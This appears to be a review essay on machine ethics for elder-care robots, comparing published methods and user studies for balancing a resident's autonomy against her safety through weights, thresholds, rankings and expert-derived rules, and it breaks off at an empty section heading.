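The test case is an automated university library that could recommend a book to a student the night before an exam because everyone else on the course has borrowed it. On the paper's figures, this would raise his chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but it would misuse the other students' data. When only the exam result mattered, the program recommended the book. Kolker and colleagues then added a ban on misusing data. Every outcome of recommending the book became indefensible, while ignoring it remained defensible in the 30% of cases where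 the student passes anyway. The program therefore ignored the book, since that option scored 0.3 and recommending it scored 0.

In HERA's model of Mr Smith, each action has one certain outcome and each outcome is open to objection, so lying and refraining tie. Uncertainty breaks the tie if, for example, double effect forbids the lie and there is a one-in-five chance that Mr Smith will exercise without it. Refraining then scores 0.2 and lying scores 0. Refraining would still win if the chance were one in a hundred, so a flat prohibition can win even when obeying it will almost certainly turn out badly. Kolker and colleagues concede that their way of combining theories is fairly simple, and that incompatible theories could produce "worst of both worlds" solutions.

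Still, the method can account for the chance of a fall, which HERA's original models can't. It also accepts words in place of exact figures, treating "probable", for instance, as about 75%, give or take 12 points. A daughter might find it easier to say that her mother will probably stay on her feet than to estimate a percentage.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that allows for sequences of actions and rankings of moral theories. In its example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live and a 25% chance that Carla dies. With each death valued at −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting −8.4, so a utilitarian would steal, but a duty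 not to steal forbids it.

A ranking determines which theory takes priority, and theories can share a rank if people are unsure which to put first. The ranking is chosen by "stakeholders", meaning the owners, regulators or affected individuals who must approve the system before deployment. A resident could therefore have a say before the robot arrives, but the procedure does not involve asking her when a conflict comes up. If nobody is there to answer, the robot chooses the action least likely to lead to an outcome it cannot defend.

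### Rules with exceptions

People can also settle many conflicts in advance and give the robot the results as rules. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a process for this, using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. Users, carers, lawyers, engineers and others start from broad principles such as autonomy and privacy. They write a simple rule for something the robot can do, look for ways the rule could cause harm, and add an exception. Then they check the revised rule for new problems.

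Their main example grows in three steps:

1. If the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
2. If the user is undressed, however, the robot keeps them closed and explains why.
3. If the user is highly distressed, it opens them after all.

The basic rule is to respect the user's autonomy. The first exception limits that autonomy to protect privacy. But a refusal could badly upset the user, so the second exception allows less privacy to prevent psychological harm. Under another rule, the robot closes the curtains before dressing someone, unless the room is on the third floor or higher.

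People settle most conflicts between principles when they write the robot's rules. Townsend and colleagues want end users to take part, and a user's instructions and refusals also affect what the robot does later. If she withholds assent, the robot has grounds to stop dressing her, although new evidence of harm could change that. She can always override a rule about culturally appropriate clothing. But the process gives her no control for reordering the exceptions herself. If nobody answers the robot, it still applies the rules, because it checks conditions instead of waiting for a decision.

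Those conditions can be hard to check. The robot has to infer distress from a person's voice and face, and deciding what counts as "highly" distressed is a moral judgement as well as a technical one. The second exception also means that a resident must become very upset before the robot obeys her, which would be frightening if it were blocking her bedroom door.

The process Townsend and colleagues describe stops when further refinement no longer adds confidence. They do not claim that anyone can list every exception, and they accept that some moral conflicts may have no resolution. They present the method as a proof of concept, so the curtains example is better evidence that people can write such rules than that the rules would work well in a home.

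### Bending a rule for the resident's benefit

A robot could instead have fixed rules and limited permission to break them, which Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) call pro-social rule bending. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, they simulate a medication-reminding robot that uses a version inspired by virtue ethics, which puts good character before rules.

The simulated resident snoozes a reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the medicine. One of the robot's rules requires it to report this to a care worker. The robot would break the rule if it instead reminded the resident again or only recorded the missed dose. It may do either only if a database of expert judgements supports the action in similar cases and the action fits the robot's "character". Three adjustable numbers define this character: how much the robot favours autonomy, how much it favours well-being,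 and how much risk it accepts.

Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters on medicines of low, medium and high importance, after either zero or two missed doses. Their examples of these medicines are a painkiller, blood pressure medication and insulin, respectively.

| Medicine and earlier missed doses | High autonomy, low risk | High autonomy, high risk | Moderate on all three | High well-being, high risk |
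|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none | Keeps reminding | Reminds again, then records | Reminds again, then records | Reminds again, then alerts |
| Painkiller, two | Keeps reminding | Reminds again, then records | Keeps reminding | Alerts at once |
| Blood pressure, none | Reminds again, then alerts | Reminds again, then alerts | Reminds again, then alerts | Alerts at once |
| Blood pressure, two; insulin, none or two | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |

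The character made no difference in three of the six cases, because the experts did not support relaxing the rule when a missed dose could do serious harm. In the other three, it changed the outcome considerably. When a resident skips a painkiller, for example, the robot might give them privacy, call a care worker, or keep raising the subject.

Two characters can end up reminding the resident endlessly. The cautious, autonomy-minded one does so because it rates only recording a missed painkiller as too risky. The moderate one does so after two missed doses, because recording would lower her well-being too much and alerting a care worker would reduce her autonomy too much. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that the cautious robot's behaviour is not ideal but defend it as predictable. A resident who wanted her autonomy respected would probably find endless reminders worse than having the missed dose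 recorded or a care worker alerted. The reminders also do little to protect her health, since a robot that only keeps reminding her is in effect letting her miss the dose.

Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of the 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for the moderate character's repeated reminders about a painkiller. The ethicists considered the character, the rules and the expert opinion, so a high rating partly reflects that a robot acted in character. In one case, one of them marked down both autonomy-minded robots for following the experts when their character suggested otherwise. No residents took part, and a single care practitioner supplied the expert judgements. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately simplified the simulation and do not intend this version for real use.

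In this account, a care facility would choose the character and could also revise the expert cases. The resident's own instructions determine the action only when the software finds more than one acceptable. Some combinations cannot be set. For example, no character would report a missed painkiller at once but leave a missed blood pressure tablet unreported, even if a resident in constant pain who disliked her blood pressure tablets wanted that.

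### Whether users can pick the answer they want

An obvious objection to user choice is that anyone who can pick the principle can pick the robot's action. If Mr Smith's daughter wants him to exercise, she can select the utilitarian principle, which makes the robot lie to him, or switch to double effect if the lie makes her uncomfortable. The principle would then only justify what she already wanted.

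Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give the objection a philosophical basis. They argue that something isn't right just because people prefer it or believe it is right, and they doubt that combining many people's preferences solves the problem. They also doubt that relying on experts does, since experts often disagree. This counts against a user's menu of principles, but also against a majority vote among stakeholders and a database of one practitioner's opinions.

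The usual reply is that choosing a principle also commits the user to its answers in other cases. If the daughter chooses the utilitarian principle so that the robot will lie about the junkyard, the robot may also tell her father that she is visiting on Sunday when she isn't, if that produces more total utility. She has to accept such results even if she dislikes them. This reply works only if she chooses a principle in advance and keeps to it, rather than switching before each decision.

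The problem remains if users can't choose, because the manufacturer then picks the principle and therefore the answers. Kim and colleagues, who are not writing about care robots, suggest a better defence of user choice. They count respect for autonomy among their ethical principles and argue that applying a principle often depends on facts about what people value. On this view, a resident's wish to walk unaided matters because respect for autonomy makes it relevant, not because wanting something makes it right. This supports letting her choose how the robot treats risks to herself. It gives much less support to letting her daughter choose for her, unless the daughter is reporting what her mother would want.

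## Making the balance between autonomy and safety adjustable

If a resident may decide how a robot treats risks to herself, she needs a control for setting this, and its design limits what she can choose. Three simple designs lead to quite different behaviour when the woman walks at night without her frame. The scores below are illustrative and run from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good).

| Action | Autonomy | Safety |
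|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | +2 | −2 |
| Remind her of the frame | +1 | 0 |
| Call her daughter | −1 | +1 |
| Block her way | −2 | +2 |

Each action gives her less autonomy and more safety than the one above it. No action is better than another on both counts, so the robot's choice depends entirely on how the control weighs autonomy against safety.

### A weight for each value

One design is a slider. The family sets a weight w for autonomy, between 0 and 1, and safety gets the rest, 1 − w. The robot multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and takes the action with the highest total:

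- Leave her alone: 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2
- Remind her: 1w + 0(1 − w) = w
- Call her daughter: −1w + 1(1 − w) = 1 − 2w
- Block her way: −2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 4w

Reminding scores higher than blocking if w > 2 − 4w, which means w > 0.4. Leaving her alone scores higher than reminding if 4w − 2 > w, which means w > 2/3. The robot therefore blocks her way at weights below 0.4, reminds her between 0.4 and 2/3, and leaves her alone above 2/3.

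| Weight on autonomy | Leave | Remind | Call | Block | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Block |
| 0.39 | −0.44 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.44 | Block |
| 0.41 | −0.36 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.36 | Remind |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.40 | −0.80 | Leave |

The robot never calls the daughter, whatever the weight w. The total for calling, 1 − 2w, is always half the total for blocking, 2 − 4w, so blocking beats calling while w is below 0.5. When w is 0.5 or higher, neither total is above zero, so the reminder beats both.

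Calling never wins because it gains less safety than blocking for each point of autonomy lost. Compared with reminding, blocking loses three points of autonomy and gains two of safety, or two-thirds of a point of safety per point of autonomy. Calling loses two points and gains one, or half a point per point. Any weights that rank calling above reminding therefore rank blocking higher still. Calling could win at some weights only if its safety score were above 4/3. If the daughter lived next door and the designer raised that score to 1.5, the robot would call her at weights between 1/3 and 3/7.

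A family might want the call even at the worse rate. They may be willing to give up some of the woman's autonomy for her safety but think physically stopping her goes too far. A weighted sum can't represent this view, because it trades autonomy for safety at the same rate however little autonomy she has left.

The missing option also makes the robot's behavior change abruptly. If the daughter moves the slider from 0.41 to 0.39, the robot switches from giving a spoken reminder to blocking the doorway, although she probably expected a small adjustment to have a small effect. The maker could forbid blocking, but that would also change the effect of the other weights.

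The effect of a slider setting depends on the scores it weights. At w = 0.5 the robot reminds the woman. If the designer had doubled all the safety scores, so that they ran from −4 to +4, blocking would total 1 and reminding 0.5 at the same weight, and the robot would block her way. A daughter who chose 0.5 to treat the two values equally could get either result, depending on a scale she never sees.

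### A minimum level of safety

In another design, the family sets the lowest safety score they will accept. The robot discards every action that scores lower and picks the remaining action with the most autonomy.

| Minimum safety score | Actions that qualify | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | All four | Leave |
| Above −2, up to 0 | Remind, call, block | Remind |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Call, block | Call |
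| Above 1, up to 2 | Block | Block |
| Above 2 | None | None |

With a suitable threshold, the robot can now choose any of the actions, including the call. An action only has to give more autonomy than every other action that is at least as safe, even if the gain in autonomy is small compared with the loss of safety. Moving the threshold gradually also changes the robot's choice one action at a time. The choice depends on the order of the safety scores and on which ones meet the threshold, so doubling every safety score doesn't change it if the designer also doubles the threshold.

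The design also has faults. It ignores how much autonomy the woman loses for a small gain in safety. If the minimum is 1 and a revised estimate puts the call at 0.99, the robot blocks her way because the call falls short by 0.01. The robot also needs a fallback for nights when no action meets the minimum. And a score of 1 has to correspond to something a family can understand, such as a chance of a serious injury, or they won't know how much risk they are accepting when they set the minimum.

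A designer could reverse the rule and have the robot choose the safest action that meets a minimum autonomy score. On a single night, this rule can also produce any of the four actions, depending on the minimum, but the two rules respond differently when circumstances change. If a wet floor lowers the safety score of the reminder from 0 to −1, a robot with a minimum safety score of 0 switches from reminding the woman to calling her daughter, and she loses autonomy. A robot with a minimum autonomy score of 1 keeps reminding her, and she bears the extra danger. A resident who hates interference might care more about which rule the robot follows than about the exact minimum.

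Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated medication robot also uses thresholds, but in a more complicated way. The more its character favours a value, the lower the score an action needs on that value before the robot may break a rule. Physical restraint counts as the worst violation of autonomy, and immediately reporting a missed dose counts the same as disobeying the resident. Only recording the missed dose scores well on autonomy, because the designers assume that the resident meant to skip it. That assumption would be wrong for someone with dementia who forgot her tablet, but the robot's action would still score well on autonomy.

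Ramanayake and Nallur defend tuning partly because it costs less. They cite an estimate that adapting a self-driving car to one locality through a rule book would take nearly 200 rules, in several different orders. Writing new rules for each care home could make the robots too expensive for the people who need them most. Changing a few thresholds is much cheaper, although someone still has to supply the scores.

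### A ranked list of values

A ranked list of values is the easiest design to explain. The robot compares the actions on the top value and uses the next value only to break a tie. It blocks the woman's way if safety comes first and leaves her alone if autonomy does. No two actions tie in this case, so the robot never reminds her or calls her daughter, whichever order the family chooses.

Coarser scores would make the list less extreme. A designer could replace the safety numbers with "safe enough" (0 or more) and "not safe enough" (below 0). Reminding, calling and blocking would then tie on safety, autonomy would break the tie, and the robot would remind her. But this is the safety threshold again, fixed at 0 by the designer rather than chosen by the family.

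### Letting ethics experts fix the balance

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, want ethicists to settle the balance in advance. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) begins with a competent adult patient who refuses a treatment. A health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored both actions on three duties (avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy), which gave 18 possible cases. They gave a learning program the accepted answers to four cases, and it derived a principle that also produced the accepted answers to the other 14. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a great benefit.

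They then applied the principle to a medication system, EthEl. A doctor enters the time a medicine is due, the most harm a missed dose could do, the most good the medicine could do, and how many hours each effect takes. As those hours pass, the case for reminding the patient grows stronger, and so does the case for notifying someone if the patient ignores the reminders. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* describes an imagined robot of this kind in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking puts off a medicine meant to make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts the delay. Later, when he will soon be in a lot of pain without it, the robot reminds him again, then finds a nurse when he ignores the reminder. The Andersons put a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions.

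Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, give the numerical conditions for the medication case. GENETH is a program that works out a principle through a dialogue with an ethicist. Here the patient refuses a medicine, and the robot can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or stay silent. For each duty, the program subtracts the score for silence from the score for notifying. Notifying is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

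1. The difference in avoiding harm is at least 1.
2. The difference in benefit is at least 3.
3. The difference in avoiding harm is at least −1, the difference in benefit is at least −3, and the difference in respect for autonomy is at least −1.

Suppose the medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable and going without it does no harm. Notifying scores 0 on harm, +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while silence scores 0, −1 and +1. The differences are 0, 2 and −2. The 0 on harm fails the first condition, the 2 on benefit falls short of the 3 required by the second, and the −2 on autonomy fails the third. If the program subtracts the other way round to test whether silence is preferable, the differences are 0, −2 and 2, which satisfy the third condition, so the robot stays silent.

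The Andersons' other refusals come out differently:

| What the patient gives up by refusing | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little comfort | 0 | 2 | −2 | No |
| Relief from debilitating symptoms | 0 | 4 | −2 | Yes, by condition 2 |
| Protection from harm | 2 | 0 | −2 | Yes, by condition 1 |

The limit of 3 for benefit came from resolving a contradiction. At first, the small comfort and the great relief had identical scores but opposite answers, so the program prompted the ethicist to change an answer or find a difference between the cases. The ethicist widened the benefit scale, and a limit of 3 now separates a difference of 2 from one of 4. The harm scale stayed at one step in each direction, so a missed tablet that leads to a mild headache scores the same as one that leads to a stroke if the doctor counts both as harm.

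In a further case, the patient doesn't respond at all to a reminder about a minor medicine, and the ethicist thinks the robot should notify someone. GENETH therefore added a fourth duty, to maximise interaction. A difference of at least 1 on this duty is now enough for the robot to notify someone, and the third condition also requires a difference of at least −1 on it. A resident keeps her privacy if she refuses a minor medicine, but the robot reports her if she doesn't answer. That is sensible if she has collapsed, but someone with moderate dementia may often fail to answer, and the robot would report her each time.

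The Andersons want the limits to come from ethicists' judgments and don't offer them to the patient as settings, but changing the limits could adjust the balance between autonomy and safety. If someone raised the benefit limit from 3 to 5, the robot would stop reporting refusals that only make the patient miss a benefit, since the difference can't exceed 4. Raising the harm limit to 3 would do the same for harm.

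Their later robot has more duties to balance. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applies the approach in simulation and on a real robot. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Anderson and Anderson, 2019) lists the robot's duties, which include following the doctor's instructions, looking for signs that the patient is incapacitated, and keeping enough charge to work. Slides hosted by Internet2 (2017), an American research network, score six actions on seven duties when a medicine is due. Reminding the patient scores 0 on autonomy, warning scores −1 and notifying scores −2. The robot reminds the patient in this case because there is a commitment to do so and no harm is expected.

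### The quarrel over expert consensus

In *Machine Ethics in Care*, the philosopher Misselhorn objects that this is paternalism by experts. She doubts that anyone is enough of an expert in ethics to make binding decisions for other people. Her argument relies on John Rawls's "burdens of judgment", the reasons careful people still disagree about morality. They may weigh the same considerations differently because they have lived different lives, or find that they can honour one value only by sacrificing another. She concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right carries special weight in care when the decision mainly affects the person receiving it. The Andersons have since tried to give public opinion some influence through crowdsourced judgments, but she thinks this only adds paternalism by the majority to paternalism by experts.

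Her example is a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, understands the consequences and risks complications that are not too serious. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy and −1 on each of the other duties. Trying again to persuade the patient scores −1 on autonomy and +1 on each of the others. Under the 2007 principle, the refusal stands because it is fully autonomous. Misselhorn writes that caregivers should "override" the patient, which makes the principle sound harsher than it is. The Andersons wrote "challenge", which here means trying again to persuade.

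The newer medication conditions support her better. If notifying replaces persuading, as in EthEl, the difference in avoiding harm is 2 and the robot informs the nurse. The Andersons narrowed the autonomy scale because they thought the medication dilemma needed a smaller range, but this removed the distinction between a fully autonomous refusal and a doubtful one. Telling a nurse is much milder than forcing someone to take a medicine, but a resident with firm religious reasons might reasonably object to the robot reporting her every time.

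Misselhorn also finds the duties too crude, since they don't separate physical health from psychological well-being or treat privacy and dignity as distinct concerns. Once the experts have settled the rule, it is the same for every patient. She would prefer a robot that learns each user's value profile. But she intends this robot for people who are physically frail and not cognitively impaired, which excludes the woman with moderate dementia. Her objection is therefore strongest for a resident who can still weigh the risks herself.

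Anderson and Anderson defend consensus by arguing that ethicists agree more often than people think. People overlook this agreement because they discuss hard moral questions and rarely discuss settled ones. The Andersons expect ethicists to agree on much of what care robots will do, and think it would be unwise to let the robots operate where ethicists cannot agree. Their method also makes a robot's decisions traceable, which a slider doesn't. A nurse who wants to know why the robot reported a refusal can look up the condition that applied and the cases behind it. The Andersons propose testing a principle by comparing the machine's answers with an ethicist's on the same dilemmas. They also warn that machines will act without any ethical constraints unless people insist on them, so rejecting an expert's rule may leave a robot with no rule at all.

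There is too little evidence of consensus to support the argument. In 2007, the Andersons took their answers from a published discussion of similar cases and assumed that bioethicists agreed with those answers. GENETH's medication principle came from a dialogue with one ethicist, and Misselhorn asks whether one is enough. Agreement also seems most likely in extreme cases, such as when someone refuses a medicine that offers only a little comfort. Reasonable people disagree about whether a woman should be allowed to risk a fall to walk around unwatched. By the Andersons' own rule, a robot should not decide this, or at least not in the same way for everyone. Experts could settle the clear cases and leave the contested ones adjustable, which would sacrifice some consistency but answer much of the charge of paternalism.

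### Reordering values for each resident

Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, also divide the work, but by type of value. They argue that carers work out what good care is while looking after a particular person, so designers shouldn't make every trade-off beforehand. In their "attentive framework", the goals of care are intrinsic values, such as safety, well-being, freedom and human rights, which designers build in permanently. Extrinsic values concern how the person wants to be treated in pursuing those goals, and the robot reorders them for each resident. For a bath, hygiene, safety and privacy are intrinsic, while independence, social connectedness and quietness are extrinsic.

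The robot, called an Attento, keeps a list of each resident's extrinsic values, graded on five levels from "most valued" to "least valued". It updates the list by asking the resident or a guardian, noting information they volunteer, consulting other carers and checking its own interpretation.

In one of their scenarios, a resident has woken late for her medicine and is getting out of bed, only partly dressed. The robot is outside and doesn't have this information. If she values privacy most, it knocks. It also knocks if she values independence most, although it could call a human carer instead. If she values social connectedness most and puts privacy and dignity near the bottom, it lets itself in and reminds her about the medicine.

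This list is less rigid than one in which the top value always decides. If the same sociable resident also rated privacy or dignity highly, the robot would probably knock, or ask another person to go in. Poulsen and Burmeister give no formula for when a lower value can restrain the top one, so a family would struggle to predict what moving a value up or down a level would do. The list also includes consent. A resident who enjoys unexpected visits may well rank it low, but that doesn't mean the robot may skip asking for her consent to other things.

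Under this division, safety is intrinsic in the night-time case, whereas autonomy appears among the values that the robot can reorder. Poulsen and Burmeister write that carers may decide how to keep a patient safe but not whether to do so. If this means a safety score of at least 1, the robot can only call the daughter or block the way. A resident who ranks autonomy first would get the call. One who ranks privacy first might have her way blocked, because a call tells her daughter what she is doing in her bedroom. Neither could choose to walk unaided and risk some bruises, which is the choice that Sorell and Draper want older people with capacity to have.

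But freedom is also an intrinsic value, and blocking her way takes it from her. The priority list covers only extrinsic values, so it doesn't resolve a conflict between two intrinsic ones. Sorting values into two types therefore leaves the hardest part of the case unresolved unless the designer also decides how much safety is enough.

Poulsen and Burmeister would run the list on a model of "computational consciousness", software meant to reproduce some functions of human awareness. They worry that an ordinary program might treat good care as preventing harm and confine patients to their beds. The danger is real, since a robot that gave weight only to safety would do much the same to the woman at her bedroom door. But a simpler program could avoid this by giving autonomy a weight or a minimum score, and a robot doesn't seem to need consciousness to follow a ranked list of values.

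### What people thought of the attentive framework

Poulsen and Burmeister call the framework "purely theoretical". They tested it in 2017 with written scenarios about a robot that delivers medicine in a nursing home, without building an Attento. They first consulted four experts: a registered nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist. Three of the four thought the framework was sensitive to values and would provide good, customised care, but they disagreed on whether it was acceptable. The computer ethicist doubted that current AI could do this. The computer scientist thought the robot could become "insufferable" if it kept checking what the resident valued.

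The experts also objected to the robot's attempts to persuade people to take their medicine. The nurse compared this with the professional code for nurses, which rules out threats, intimidation and lying. The robotics academic pointed out that a resident might already have taken the dose without the robot detecting it, so pressure could lead to a double dose. Poulsen and Burmeister removed direct persuasion from the scenarios before the next stage.

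That stage was an online survey with 102 respondents, 50 of whom completed it. Each respondent imagined being the older person in two scenarios, while the value at the top of the list changed three times in each. The completed surveys gave these results:

| Value at the top of the list | Said the robot behaved appropriately | Would trust its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
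| Respect | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Dignity | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Privacy | 45 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Independence | 41 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Social connectedness | 38 of 50 | 37 of 50 |

Dignity stands out because more people rejected the robot's behaviour (25) than approved of it. The article doesn't describe that scenario, so the reason is unclear, but people seem to have disagreed about what respecting dignity requires. That is a problem for any control labelled with the names of values, because a resident who puts dignity first may not mean the same thing by "dignity" as the programmer did.

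About two-thirds of respondents said they were likely or very likely to use such a robot, and 82% wanted to be able to change how it makes decisions. Only 20% would trust it inherently, while 66% would first need to understand how it decides. These figures are stronger evidence that people want control than that the framework provides it. In the scenarios, the robot had already worked out correctly what the resident valued, which may be the hardest part in practice. Respondents also didn't compare it with a robot that had fixed priorities. Only 12 of those who finished the survey were between 50 and 79. Ten said they were likely or very likely to use the robot, and two were undecided.

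Some comments suggested limits to reordering the values. One respondent wanted no compromise on health for the sake of socialising, and another thought privacy should give way only in an emergency. Both views are closer to setting a fixed minimum for a value than to letting any value move up or down the list.

The demand for control also conflicts with the software that Poulsen and Burmeister recommend. They admit that patients probably couldn't examine or change how a conscious robot makes ethical decisions. A resident could still tell it that she now values independence more than company, but she couldn't check how much difference that made.

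## Finding out which setting a resident wants

On its first night in a home, a robot has to act before anyone has asked the resident what she wants or watched how she reacts. It uses its default setting until someone with permission changes it. A resident who never looks for the controls will keep that default for as long as she has the robot.

### Starting from autonomy

Sorell and Draper's framework is in effect a proposal for this default. They list six values for the design of care robots. Besides autonomy, independence and safety, these are:

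- enablement, which is having the means to carry out one's goals and choices
- privacy, which is being able to pursue them unobserved
- social connectedness, which is regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

When the values conflict, autonomy should normally take priority, because an older person is an adult. A middle-aged man is free to see a woman his family disapproves of, even if he depends on his daughter for meals and laundry. To justify treating an older man differently, one has to show that something about age makes him less able to run his own life. Poor mobility and a worsening memory are not enough, because we don't take decisions away from a 40-year-old who is injured or forgetful. Cognitive impairment might be enough, so this argument doesn't cover the woman with moderate dementia.

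The priority of autonomy also affects how a robot should handle the other values. Sorell and Draper think privacy lets people find out their own limits without being watched, so the robot should not normally report on a resident or let anyone in without her permission. If a sensor detects a flood, the robot may cut off the water, but it should then ask her, not an outsider, what to do next. She also chooses her own company, since more social contact can simply empower busybodies. Enablement is harder to reconcile with autonomy, because a robot that refuses to fetch a drink so that its user has to walk to the kitchen overrides her choice in order to preserve an ability. Sorell and Draper suggest that whether the robot should do this may depend on what she agreed to when it arrived.

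The resident's autonomy no longer takes priority when respecting it would threaten her life or do her serious harm. The robot should abandon a task if she falls or her vital signs suddenly change, and it may sometimes have to report a fall against her wishes. Sorell and Draper point out that a human helper who respected her autonomy would do the same, because death and medical emergencies also end autonomy. They don't say exactly where serious harm begins, so a designer would have to define it by something a robot can measure, such as how many minutes someone has been on the floor.

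The robot gives walking-frame prompts by default, with an off switch that protects the user's right to refuse them. This shows that a default can favour autonomy without leaving people alone. Whether the prompts start on or off matters little for users who can find and understand the switch, but those who can't are left with the starting setting.

### What older people and carers thought

The same two researchers then checked whether potential users shared their priorities. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, report on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Some groups consisted of older people, some of relatives and friends who cared for them, and some of paid carers. They discussed four invented cases:

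- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and needs to move about. She ignores the robot's prompts to walk and tells the nurse that she is moving more.
- Frank, 89, talks about fishing with one old friend. His daughter wants the robot to steer him towards an online fishing forum.
- Nina, 70, has been irritable since a stroke. She often shouts at her daughter, and two cleaners have refused to go on working for her. Her robot withholds help until she says please and thank you.
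- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and plays online poker through the robot. He once lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection, but he still doesn't want the robot to alert his daughters-in-law when he falls.

Participants usually looked for an agreement before deciding whose wishes should prevail. The older people suggested compromises, such as Frank trying the forum once. Family carers relied on persuasion, and one suggestion was to open the forum on Frank's screen as if by accident. Paid carers negotiated and were the least willing to settle a conflict in the older person's favour. If no agreement was possible, participants tended to put autonomy ahead of every value except safety.

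Participants were much warier of persuasion by a robot. A robot never tires, so it could keep prompting Marie until she gave in, which they regarded as coercion. Some also worried that she would become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her drinks.

The predominant view in all the groups was that Louis's safety came first, so the robot should call for help after a fall even if he had told it not to. But most participants wanted him to have a chance to get up before it called. One Dutch paid carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot, but the groups never agreed on how long the delay should be. Louis could adjust the delay within narrow limits and perhaps choose someone other than his daughters-in-law to receive the call, but he could not turn the alert off.

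This supports calling the daughter if her mother is on the floor and can't get up. It gives little support for blocking the doorway to prevent a fall, since Louis keeps his freedom to walk about and participants generally disliked the idea of a robot asserting itself.

It is less clear how much the study confirms the framework. Draper and Sorell wrote the cases to bring out conflicts between their six values, then coded the transcripts partly by looking for those values, so it isn't surprising that they found no need for a seventh. They concede that the cases almost certainly biased the results. The finding about falls is more persuasive because it went somewhat against their view, and led them to conclude that safety may matter more than they had supposed. They didn't count opinions or try to generalise from them. The robot in the study was also meant for people whose minds were still sound,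 although participants recognised that declining mental abilities might justify giving someone's choices less weight.

Some participants settled disputes by assuming that the older person had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived. Draper and Sorell develop this into a procedure for finding out which setting a resident wants. Someone tells her, preferably face to face, what the robot can do and how she can refuse its functions, and asks which ones would be useful to her. She then lives with the robot for a trial period, and perhaps without it for another, to compare the two. She can normally veto sharing her data with particular people. She might also be able to pause the monitoring briefly, although a carer who mistreats her could pressure her into doing so.

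A trial would probably reveal more than an interview, because few people know how they would feel about a machine that reminds them every night to use a walking frame. But a trial takes time and needs someone to run it, and the resident has to compare the weeks with and without the robot from memory.

### Preferences that change with the task

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* reports interviews with 23 people at a nursing home: eight caregivers, five residents, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They discussed a robot that would find residents, remind them of therapy sessions and walk them to the therapy room. After some open questions, each interviewee chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks. The interviews and two focus groups together produced a list of 22 values. Competence came up most often,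 followed by individuality, trust and safety.

People's priorities depended on the task. Everyone agreed that a resident may refuse to go to therapy. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting her refusal, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Priorities changed when a resident wanted to walk back to her room alone after the session. One caregiver said that safety comes first then, because some residents cannot judge the danger.

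The residents also differed. One was content for the robot to knock, come in and explain why it was there, while another said it should not enter without permission. Five residents are too few to show how common either view is, but they are enough to show a problem with giving autonomy a single weight for everything the robot does, because someone might welcome the robot into her bedroom and still refuse to let it walk her down the corridor.

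Another study asked how much control people want over a household robot. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, surveyed 21 people about four ways of running Hello Robot's Stretch. Participants rated how much sense of agency each version would give them, meaning the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their results. They used a five-point scale. The estimates from the researchers' statistical model work out as follows:

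| How the robot works | Sense of agency compared with operating it oneself |
|---|---|
| The user operates it remotely | 0 |
| It learns from the user's demonstrations, then acts by itself | −0.87 |
| The manufacturer programs it and it acts by itself | −1.88 |
| A hired professional operates it remotely | −2.00 |

Who controlled the robot mattered more to people's sense of agency than whether it acted by itself. A robot that worked alone but followed the user's own teaching reduced that sense less than half as much as one that a stranger operated or a manufacturer programmed. This is encouraging for adjustable robots, because a resident who had taught her robot herself could let it act alone and still feel fairly in control.

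Participants also ranked the four versions for various household tasks, and Yang and colleagues analysed the rankings for six of these tasks. People wanted more control for tasks that seemed riskier, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. Their trust in the professional operator also affected their choices.

However, these results may not carry over to care robots. The 21 participants, recruited at an American university, were all between 18 and 34, and 18 were women. They watched a 90-second video and imagined the rest. In the allergy example, they wanted control to protect someone else, whereas a resident who wants to walk unaided wants control so that she can take a risk herself. Wanting control for the first reason is poor evidence that someone would want it for the second.

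### The moral avatar

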